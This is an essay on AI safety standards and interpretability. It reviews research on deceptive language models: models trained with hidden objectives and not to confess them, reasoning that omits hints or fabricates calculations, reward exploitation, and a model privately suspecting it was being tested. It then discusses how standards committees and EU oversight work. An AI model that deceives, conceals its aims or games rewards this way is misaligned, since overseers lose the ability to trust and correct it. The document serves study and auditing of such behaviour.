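Safety standards for AI agents could require developers to supply evidence about what their models compute, but researchers disagree about whether this would help. Some argue that behavioural tests cannot rule out a hidden aim, because a deceptive model would behave well in them. Others reply that the methods for examining a model's internals are too unreliable for a rule to depend on. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem in high-stakes decisions by using models simple enough for people to understand.

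### Why behaviour may not be enough

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he argues that training could give a language model a tendency to deceive that nobody intended, because developers choose the architecture, data and training method but don't program the mechanisms that result. A model with this tendency could also deceive testers who look for it by talking to the model. Amodei compares such testing to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may yield some information but is unreliable.

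Evidence from inside a model could provide an independent check on whether it is aligned, because training rewards a model for its outputs and may teach it to look aligned without being so. Amodei therefore wants developers to use interpretability mainly for testing models, not for training them. They should not train a model to produce reassuring activations, and they should use internal findings sparingly to correct a training run, because each correction makes the check slightly less independent.

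Amodei nevertheless opposes legally requiring companies to test models' internal mechanisms at this stage, because he thinks it isn't clear what a law should ask them to do. He would prefer a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. He would bet strongly that a reliable "MRI for AI" will exist within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to be able to detect most model problems by 2027. Anthropic also hopes interpretability will give it a commercial advantage where customers need explanations, so it could profit from a strict requirement for such tests.

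### Why a clause could come too early

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that studying a model's internals was the only realistic way to make powerful AI highly reliable. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he still accepts that outputs can mislead, but argues that internal methods have equally deep problems. One is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A single neuron then helps represent many unrelated concepts, which researchers have to disentangle with imperfect tools.

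Researchers may find a mechanism for deception in a model, but if they find none, they also can't easily show that they didn't miss one, because even someone who understood 99% of the model would not know what the remaining 1% does. Nanda expects that, without a breakthrough, neither internal nor behavioural methods will be highly reliable against an AI far more intelligent than people. He recommends combining many imperfect methods, such as reading and editing a model's written reasoning, giving it apparent opportunities to misbehave, and questioning several copies that cannot coordinate their answers. Interpretability is a valuable addition because it tends to fail in different cases from the other methods.

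One reader, commenting on the essay, defends internal evidence. Companies work hard to make commercial models' answers friendly, whereas little such work goes into the models used in academic experiments. Behavioural tests that work well in the laboratory may therefore work less well on real products, whose activations could be more informative than their answers.

Nanda does not discuss standards, but his argument implies a problem for them. If a clause required internal evidence without specifying how good it must be, the developer would choose the tool, and a weak tool would be the most likely to find nothing wrong. An auditor might receive a diagram of harmless concepts and have no way to tell how much it left out, so the clause would make the model look safer without improving its safety.

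### Why some decisions could go to simpler models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin objects to explaining an opaque model afterwards. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases, which the person affected can't identify. Rudin also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate. She finds that when the data has meaningful variables, such as age or income, careful work on a simple model often makes it as accurate as an opaque one. In one of her examples, a few rules about age and criminal history predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

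Cynthia Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder rule would require companies to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. Suppose a bank's neural network correctly predicts the outcome of 88% of loans, and a simple points table 86%. The bank would have to publish both figures, and a regulator could ask whether the extra two percentage points justify using a system that nobody can interpret. An auditor could check the figures without a theory of how neural networks work internally.

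The objection to Rudin's proposal is that it does not help with general-purpose models. Nobody has a points table that can write software or hold a conversation, so there is no interpretable alternative to compare with the language model. The proposal can keep a language model from deciding on loans, and that would justify a separate clause in a standard. But it offers no way to check a language model that works as a programmer or network administrator.

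### What models leave out of their written reasoning

Evidence about internal mechanisms would matter less if a model's written reasoning reliably included what influenced its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

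*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that the reasoning is complete. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning disclosed this in under 2% of cases.

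Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the answers it influenced, and this rate depended more on model family and training method than on size. In a separate keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. A company that shows an assessor only the final answers may therefore be withholding most of the useful evidence.

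These rates also depend on the classification method. Young cites an earlier comparison in which three automatic methods classified the same 10,276 cases and gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A standard that sets a pass mark for honest reasoning would also have to specify the method, or a developer could gain several points by switching to another.

The experiments support Amodei's distrust of models' descriptions of themselves. But the researchers found the omissions by changing the questions, not by examining activations. They could do this because they had introduced the cause themselves and knew what to look for. The method is of little use for detecting an influence that nobody has thought of, and internal evidence might have an advantage there.

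### Searching for a hidden objective

A 2025 auditing exercise came closer to that situation. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a secret objective and asked other researchers to find it. The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model acquired it. The model was first trained on invented research reports, which said that reward models have odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to satisfy some of these preferences, and it began to satisfy others that appeared only in the reports. Marks and colleagues also penalised it for mentioning the preferences, so it did not reveal its motive when asked.

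Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and failed. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, where each feature ideally corresponds to one concept.

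The successful teams had the training data as well as the activations, so the result doesn't show how much seeing the activations helped, although people often take it as support for internal access. Searching the training data by meaning was also a good way to find the objective. The exercise is better evidence for giving auditors several kinds of generous access than for any one method.

Lindsey and colleagues later gave an example of strong internal evidence of a hidden aim. In the same model, they found a feature that represented the reward models' supposed preferences. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only 1 of 100 when they presented the same text outside a conversation. One of the supposed preferences was for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When the researchers suppressed this feature and related ones, the probability of such a verse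 fell from about 48% to 12%. They had the advantage of already knowing the objective.

A much larger test was less favourable to internal tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make up to ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which succeeded if any guess was right.

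| Tools the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated audit of the model's behaviour | 30.9% |
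| Altering the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Of the tools in the table, only the one in the last row works on the model's internals, and it made the agent perform worse. Other internal tools did better on easy targets. The five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had only the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference when the models had learned from example conversations.

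Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate clues and still not help, because the agent sometimes neglected the tool, failed to separate its clues from noise or drew no useful hypothesis from them. The figures show that an auditor with full access and a promising tool can still miss the problem. They don't establish a limit on what internal methods can achieve, since a more capable investigator might do better.

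### How much circuit tracing explains

Circuit tracing tries to reconstruct the steps by which a model reaches an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a replacement for parts of the model, built from features that people can often interpret. For a given prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output. They remove the weak connections and draw the rest as a graph. They then suppress or insert some of the features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as expected from the graph.

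Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their attribution graph suggested that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

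The method can also expose invented reasoning. In one problem, the model had to calculate the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and a user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The model could not calculate the cosine. The graph showed that it worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8, which it then presented as the result of a calculation. When it found the square root of 0.64, by contrast, it did use the square root of 64, as it had written. Both written explanations would look plausible to a reader who couldn't check the arithmetic.

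Circuit tracing leaves a lot unexplained. On a small test model, the largest interpretable replacement model chose the same next word as the original in about half of the cases that Ameisen and colleagues selected for difficulty. Adding corrections can make the outputs match exactly for one prompt, but nobody can interpret the corrections, and the mechanisms may still differ. The method also does not explain why a model moves information from one word to another, which is sometimes the most important part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues say that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then into only a small part of the mechanism.

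A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous aim. Their method would detect such an aim in a quarter of cases and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes:

(0.10 × 0.75) ÷ (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

The search has hardly changed their assessment. With a method that detects 99% of dangerous aims, the chance of such an aim would fall to about 0.1%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise write of their own work that a failure to find problems would justify only "a very modest update" in a formal safety argument.

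### The setback for sparse autoencoders

A popular technique can quickly fall out of favour, as happened at Google DeepMind, where researchers had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders by 2025. To find out whether the tool was useful in practice, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested it on a task with a measurable result, recognising harmful user requests from a model's activations. They compared it with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that adds up the activations using weights learned from labelled examples.

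Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe and classifiers based on sparse autoencoder features on 4,046 requests. They then tested them on 3,850 requests of a different kind, including harmful ones that used unfamiliar tricks to get past a model's safeguards. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, the linear probe ranked them correctly more than 99.9% of the time. A single sparse autoencoder feature did much worse. About 20 features together could fit the training examples, but were clearly less accurate than the probe on the new kind of request. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, and DeepMind gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

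The outcome counts against one internal method but supports another, since the linear probe also reads activations. The probe's weakness is that someone must first supply labelled examples of what it should detect. Sparse autoencoders need no such labels, and in the same project they revealed that the data was flawed. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect question marks. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that this is the proper use of sparse autoencoders, which they consider powerful for discovering unknown concepts but less effective for acting on known ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, because simple alternatives found faulty data and misleading correlations about as well.

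*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) bears on the worry that a picture of a model's internals can be reassuring but wrong. It used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features to test how many of those features four types of autoencoder could recover. In the more realistic of two set-ups, three types recovered only 7–9% and the best recovered 43%. Yet all four reproduced the activations well, accounting for 71% of their variation.

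The researchers then built autoencoders for real language models, with important parts left at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model, compared with 0.72. A developer could therefore give an auditor a set of labelled features that scores well on the usual measures but reflects little of what the autoencoder learned about the model. A standard that required interpretable features, or even set a minimum score, would not prevent this.

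### Newer internal tools

Research has since moved towards narrower questions. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team no longer tries to explain a model completely and instead chooses tasks on which it can measure progress. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, where adding a pattern to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he also describes himself as a convert to probes, which he calls boring but effective.

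Anthropic has continued to develop more ambitious tools. In June, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described sparse autoencoders as valuable and presented a new variant. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate activations into readable text. This kind of tool helped Anthropic find that Claude Mythos Preview had suspected it was being tested without writing so.

Findings like this make it hard to defend a standard that ignores activations altogether. But a tool that turns activations into fluent sentences could also write fluent sentences that are wrong. An assessor who reads "the model suspects a test" needs separate evidence of how often the tool reports this when it is false.

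A standards committee could write a useful clause before neural networks are fully understood. It could give assessors access to the model, require developers to report their internal analyses, or require them to test their analysis tools on models with known properties.

### Giving assessors access to the model

An access clause could read, "The developer shall give assessors the weights, activations and training data they need for their tests." This would go further than the EU's Code of Practice, which requires access to activations only as appropriate. The auditing exercise supports including training data, since the only team that failed had neither the data nor the weights. *AuditBench* supports adding ways of prompting the model that ordinary chat services seldom offer, such as making it continue raw text.

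Examining a model's internal mechanisms is expensive because many of the tools have to be built anew for each model. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end chip to train each autoencoder for small models. The replacement model used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and Ameisen and colleagues warn of significant cost and effort before the first prompt can be traced. Few assessment bodies could afford to repeat this for every new version. The clause could reduce the cost by requiring developers to share tools they have already built, but assessors would then depend on the developers.

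Secrecy is a more serious objection. A stolen copy of the weights would let a competitor use the model and let an attacker strip out its safeguards. Assessors could avoid taking a copy by running their own programs on the developer's computers and leaving with only the results. Training data are harder to protect this way, because anyone searching the data has to read them, and they may contain personal information or licensed material.

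A clause requiring access to a model's internals would have to bind the model's developer, because a vendor that only rents the model cannot give assessors that access. Assessors can usually check a credit-scoring network without seeing its internals, so it makes sense to require full access only for general-purpose models and agents. It also makes sense to require assessors to show that they can use this access.

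### Reporting what analysts did and missed

A reporting clause would leave the choice of methods to the developer but require an account of the results, including failures. For each model, the report could state:

- which internal analyses the developer ran, and on which version
- how many prompts it tried, and for how many the analysis gave a usable result
- which parts of the computation the method does not cover
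- whether the developer used any of the findings in training

The last item follows from Amodei's comparison with an exam. If a developer has trained a model until a probe for deception stops reacting, a negative result from that probe is much weaker evidence than it was before the training. An assessor needs to know whether this happened, and cannot find out by examining the finished model.

This clause is the easiest of the three to comply with, and it is close to the disclosure duty that Amodei proposes. A developer that has analysed nothing could comply by saying so in one sentence, which would still give buyers some information. But a company that reports useful results for a quarter of its prompts may appear less careful than a competitor that publishes three successful examples without saying how many prompts it tried. The standard would therefore need fixed headings and compulsory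 totals, so that developers could not leave out their failures.

Even then, the totals would be hard to compare, because researchers have no agreed measure of how much of a model they understand. Two companies might each explain a quarter of their prompts, but one company's quarter could be arithmetic questions and the other's could be requests for dangerous chemicals. A committee could ask for results on a common set of prompts, although developers might then concentrate on explaining those.

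Companies will also object that a detailed report reveals trade secrets and shows attackers where the monitoring is weak. A published description of a probe might also enter the training data of a later model. Giving the authority a full report and publishing a shorter version would meet most of this objection, but outside researchers, who are often the best people to spot a flawed analysis, would see less detail.

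### Testing the tools on planted properties

A validation clause would apply to any tool a developer relies on to show that its model is safe. Before using the tool, the developer would have to measure how often it detects a deliberately planted property and how often it reports one that isn't there. A large model with a planted property would serve the same purpose as the reference network that metrology would need, whose dependence on postcodes is known.

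The materials for such a test already exist. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models, the training data and the investigating agent. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. Korznikov and colleagues propose their near-random autoencoders as a routine control, so a standard could require a tool to perform clearly better than its random version.

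Any pass mark would have to allow for the small number of cases. If a tool found all 14 planted behaviours when tested on one model for each, its true detection rate for behaviours of that kind could still plausibly be as low as 81%. Testing all 56 models provides less evidence than 56 independent cases would, because each behaviour appears in four models. The set also has no models without a planted behaviour, so a testing body would have to add some to measure how often a tool wrongly reports one.

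Results also depend on which models a tool is tested on. The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded in 86.6% of investigations when the models had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but in only 58.0% overall. Developers would pick easy test models if they could, so a standard could specify the mix and keep some of the models secret.

Running such tests is expensive. Testing a single set of tools requires 896 investigations, sixteen for each of the 56 models. Tools that read activations usually work on only one model, so a developer would also have to plant behaviours in copies of its own model and guard those copies, since a leaked one might be dangerous. This adds modestly to the largest companies' training costs but could be prohibitive for a small firm, which is another reason to confine the duty to developers of the most capable models.

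The strongest objection to the test is that a tool could find planted aims and still miss those a model developed itself. A behaviour that researchers plant in a few hours of extra training may be stored differently from an aim that develops over months, and a capable model might hide its own aim better than a planted one. Passing would therefore be only a minimum requirement. Failing would be more informative, because a tool that misses most of the aims its users know about should not be used to argue that a model has none.

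With a validation clause, standards writers also would not have to decide in advance whether internal or behavioural methods are better. The clause could require evidence of a detection rate, measured on the same models whether the developer uses linear probes, circuit tracing or varied questioning. Based on results from early 2026, a developer auditing for planted behaviours would do best with behavioural tools. If internal tools improve as Amodei expects, developers would switch to them without a change to the standard.

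## Whether the omissions come from the science or from the committees

The public texts of the ISO/IEC, European and Chinese standards do not require developers to validate their analysis tools or banks to check the reasons in their refusal letters. Neither requirement would depend on a complete theory of neural networks. Checking the letters would take even less theory than validating the tools, since a bank could alter some applications and rerun them. One explanation for the omissions is that standards record settled practice, and the analysis of models' internals is not settled. The other is that companies hold many of the committee seats, have secrets to protect and benefit from light rules, while committees set difficult subjects aside to meet deadlines.

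### How committees agree on a clause

Suppose an expert wants a standard to require providers to show that the reasons a system reports for its outputs are what caused them. She would submit the sentence to a working group in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, and the group's convenor would judge whether the experts had reached consensus. ISO and IEC do not require unanimity, but no important interest may keep up its opposition on a substantial point, so a determined group of objectors can keep a sentence out.

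National bodies then comment on a committee draft and, for an International Standard, vote on a later draft. That draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Because the vote is on the whole text, a country that wants the expert's omitted sentence restored has to decide whether to oppose the entire draft over it.

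In JTC 21, the European committee, experts also draft in working groups, and national delegations vote after consulting "mirror committees" at home. Four organisations, which represent small firms, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups, receive EU funding to take part but have no vote. Seven Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law but do not draft. The finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone in a member country can comment, and then normally to a formal vote.

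SC 42 and JTC 21 share much of their work. ISO and CEN have avoided duplicating each other's work since 1991 under the Vienna Agreement (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). ISO leads where experts already agree on a problem, and CEN adopts the result or builds on it. If SC 42 leaves something out, a European standard can omit it too unless someone in JTC 21 adds it.

### The case that the science is not ready

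The best support for this explanation is the European Commission's checklist for assessing harmonised standards, which it described in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. A standard's wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. A clause requiring developers to trace a model's circuits would probably fail, because two competent laboratories could build different replacement models and explain the same answer differently.

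The committees also have too few people who could write such a clause. About 200 participants registered for JTC 21's plenary meeting in November 2025, where the Commission told them that a shortage of technical expertise was largely responsible for the delays, according to the December issue of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Slides on the website of the Council of the EU describe the AI standards as the first of their kind and many of the experts as new to drafting standards.

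But committees also write standards on unsettled subjects. JTC 21 is writing measures and requirements for bias, which is also disputed. China's GB/T 45654 requires providers to look for backdoors but doesn't prescribe a method, and ISO created the Technical Specification partly for subjects that are still developing.

Although unsettled science is a good explanation for the lack of a duty to examine activations, it doesn't adequately explain why there is no duty to test whether a stated reason caused the decision. Researchers were using intervention tests well before TS 6254 appeared, and two auditors who rerun the same altered application on the same version of a network should get the same answer.

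### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) has the most detailed public figures on JTC 21. The organisation campaigns against corporate influence in the EU and later filed the complaint to the Ombudsman. It searched mostly on LinkedIn and found 143 people who claimed to take part. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The organisation could not confirm every claim, and the list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200.

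The Commission acknowledged at the time that industry was in the majority. But in its 2026 reply, it cited a survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission had an interest in this result too, because it was defending its supervision of the process.

The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. The survey may have counted consultants as independents. Counted that way, the campaign group's data also show corporate employees in the minority, at 38%. Whom the consultants work for would then matter, but they do not have to declare it.

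The national committees behind the votes look more one-sided. Corporate Europe Observatory found that two of the 89 members of BSI's AI committee came from civil society, as did 4% of the members of its French counterpart. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's earlier study, *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), most experts described prohibitive barriers to civil society participation, including the time it takes.

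Companies also have a motive to keep the standards undemanding. An unnamed member of both committees told the campaign group that "requirements cost industry a lot of money" and that lobbying had often kept ISO/IEC texts at the level of recommendations. TS 6254 fits this description, although a committee with no corporate members might also have chosen guidance for a developing subject. Concern for secrecy is evident in ISO/IEC 12792, which accepts that disclosing proprietary source code may be inappropriate. Vendors would object more strongly to a duty to hand over activations, but not to a test with altered applications, because the test reveals nothing about how they built the network.

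The number of corporate participants does not always decide the outcome. According to the same expert, large technology companies and the United States pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to be the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard in SC 42 and was also the editor for quality management in JTC 21. The dispute took up more than a year, and the companies lost. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because it treats risk as risk to the organisation, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead.

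The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also fits this explanation poorly. Corporate Europe Observatory described its drafting as at least as friendly to industry as standard-setting, yet the finished code provides for access to activations where appropriate. The Commission's request could explain the difference. Before JTC 21 voted on anything, the request limited it to high-risk systems and required it to consider only accepted good practice.

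If civil society groups had held more seats, the standards might have left out something different. ANEC, which represents consumers in JTC 21, has prepared a checklist for judging whether AI standards protect fundamental rights, and has studied AI in financial services. Groups with these concerns would have good reason to demand that refused applicants receive a truthful letter, but less reason to spend their limited time on the activations of a language model.

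### The decision to speed up the European work

The effect of deadlines is better documented. On 30 September 2025, the technical board that oversees JTC 21 postponed all new projects not directly linked to the Commission's request (ETUC, *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, November 2025). The pause lasts until the working groups have dealt with the public comments on the requested standards. An expert could not have started a separate European standard on testing model internals during the pause.

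Two weeks later, CEN and CENELEC decided that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would still receive each draft for information and final comments. The decision also allowed standards to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry.

MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that the leaders of several of the AI projects opposed giving the drafts to hand-picked experts and wanted the usual consensus-building back. Several committee members also warned of "serious unintended consequences", according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. The committee's chair then took the concerns into account in a plan for carrying out the measures.

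The objectors had a point that the new procedure could affect the content of the standards. Commenting during the enquiry is an outsider's main chance to get a missing clause into a standard, and under the new procedure even a persuasive comment may have to wait for the second edition. The committee had already set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks to save time while drafting the risk management standard, and it planned to return to them in 2026.

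The Commission blames the hurry on a lack of expertise. 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group that takes part in JTC 21 and opposed postponing the Act, mainly blames industry in its *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, sees the missed deadline as an opportunity for the Commission to issue common specifications after a more open public process, but in February 2026 the Commission was not planning to issue any.

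Neither the international TS 6254 nor the Chinese GB/T 45654 requires anyone to show that a stated reason was the real cause. The AI Act set no deadline for either document, so European deadlines cannot explain this omission.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that the Commission was letting private bodies write rules with legal effect behind closed doors. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September.

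The argument rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development closely. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to the finished texts.

In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work and review the results, but said the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content. It argued that the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, arguing that they would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of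 expertise it needs.

The Commission added that it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. CEN and CENELEC's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or employer without consent. So even the officials supervising the process may be unable to tell from the records how many votes or comments come from one company.

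Anjinho was only partly satisfied. She wrote in a letter of 30 April 2026 that important issues remained, especially access to minutes and the committee's composition (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She closed the case on 25 November. According to the summary of her decision, European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

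The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether industry influenced JTC 21. The complaint was about openness and balance in general and did not depend on what any draft says about explanations.

### China's part in the international texts

China's market regulator, SAMR, announced in November 2026 that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, divides them into 29 foundational standards and 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The foundational standards cover areas including data governance, human-computer interaction, and security and trustworthiness. SAMR has an interest in reporting a high number, and the report does not list the 78 standards or define what it means to lead one.

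The clearest case on trustworthiness is a guideline on the risks of generative AI, which SAMR says China developed jointly with several other countries. The guideline is probably TS 25568, a specification with a matching title that ETUC lists among the projects of SC 42's trustworthiness group. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, as of January 2025 a vice-president of the Chinese company Huawei's research arm also chaired SC 42, and Huawei employees were among the convenors of its working groups.

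These positions give China influence over which projects start and how the discussions run, but we can't tell from them which clauses it proposed. One possible sign of Chinese influence on the text would be an international standard that repeats TC260's recommendation that explanations accurately reflect how a system produces its results. The definitions in TS 6254 instead allow justifications. This is weak evidence against Chinese influence, because TC260 published its framework only about six months before the March 2025 draft. TS 25568 will be a fairer test because Chinese experts are helping to write it.

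### What would tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would be a written proposal for a clause on internal evidence, together with the committee's reasons for rejecting it. An objection that no method gives reproducible results would support the scientific explanation. Complaints about cost or trade secrets would point to company interests. A ruling that the proposal came too late would point to the deadline, and a ruling that it fell outside the Commission's request would point to the Commission.

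The minutes and working documents that might contain such a proposal are not public. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, and ETUC's newsletter, which follows both JTC 21 and SC 42, describes the progress of drafts without attributing clauses to anyone. So an outsider cannot tell from these sources whether a committee rejected the idea or nobody suggested it.

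An expert who did make such a proposal might be able to publish it, because CEN and CENELEC's copyright policy allows contributors to keep using their own text as long as this does not harm the use of the common work. The code of conduct would still prevent her from naming those who opposed it.

The European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, reached its public enquiry in spring 2026, but transparency is now covered separately in prEN 18229-2. The enquiry on that part is a better way to tell whether omissions come from the science or from the committee. Anyone in a member country could propose that providers change the cause named in an explanation, rerun the system and report how often the output changes. This test would require no access to weights, reveal no design secrets and fall within the subject of Article 13. The committee could still defer it to the next edition to save time. If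 the committee left it out of that edition too, neither unsettled science nor the deadline would be a convincing reason.
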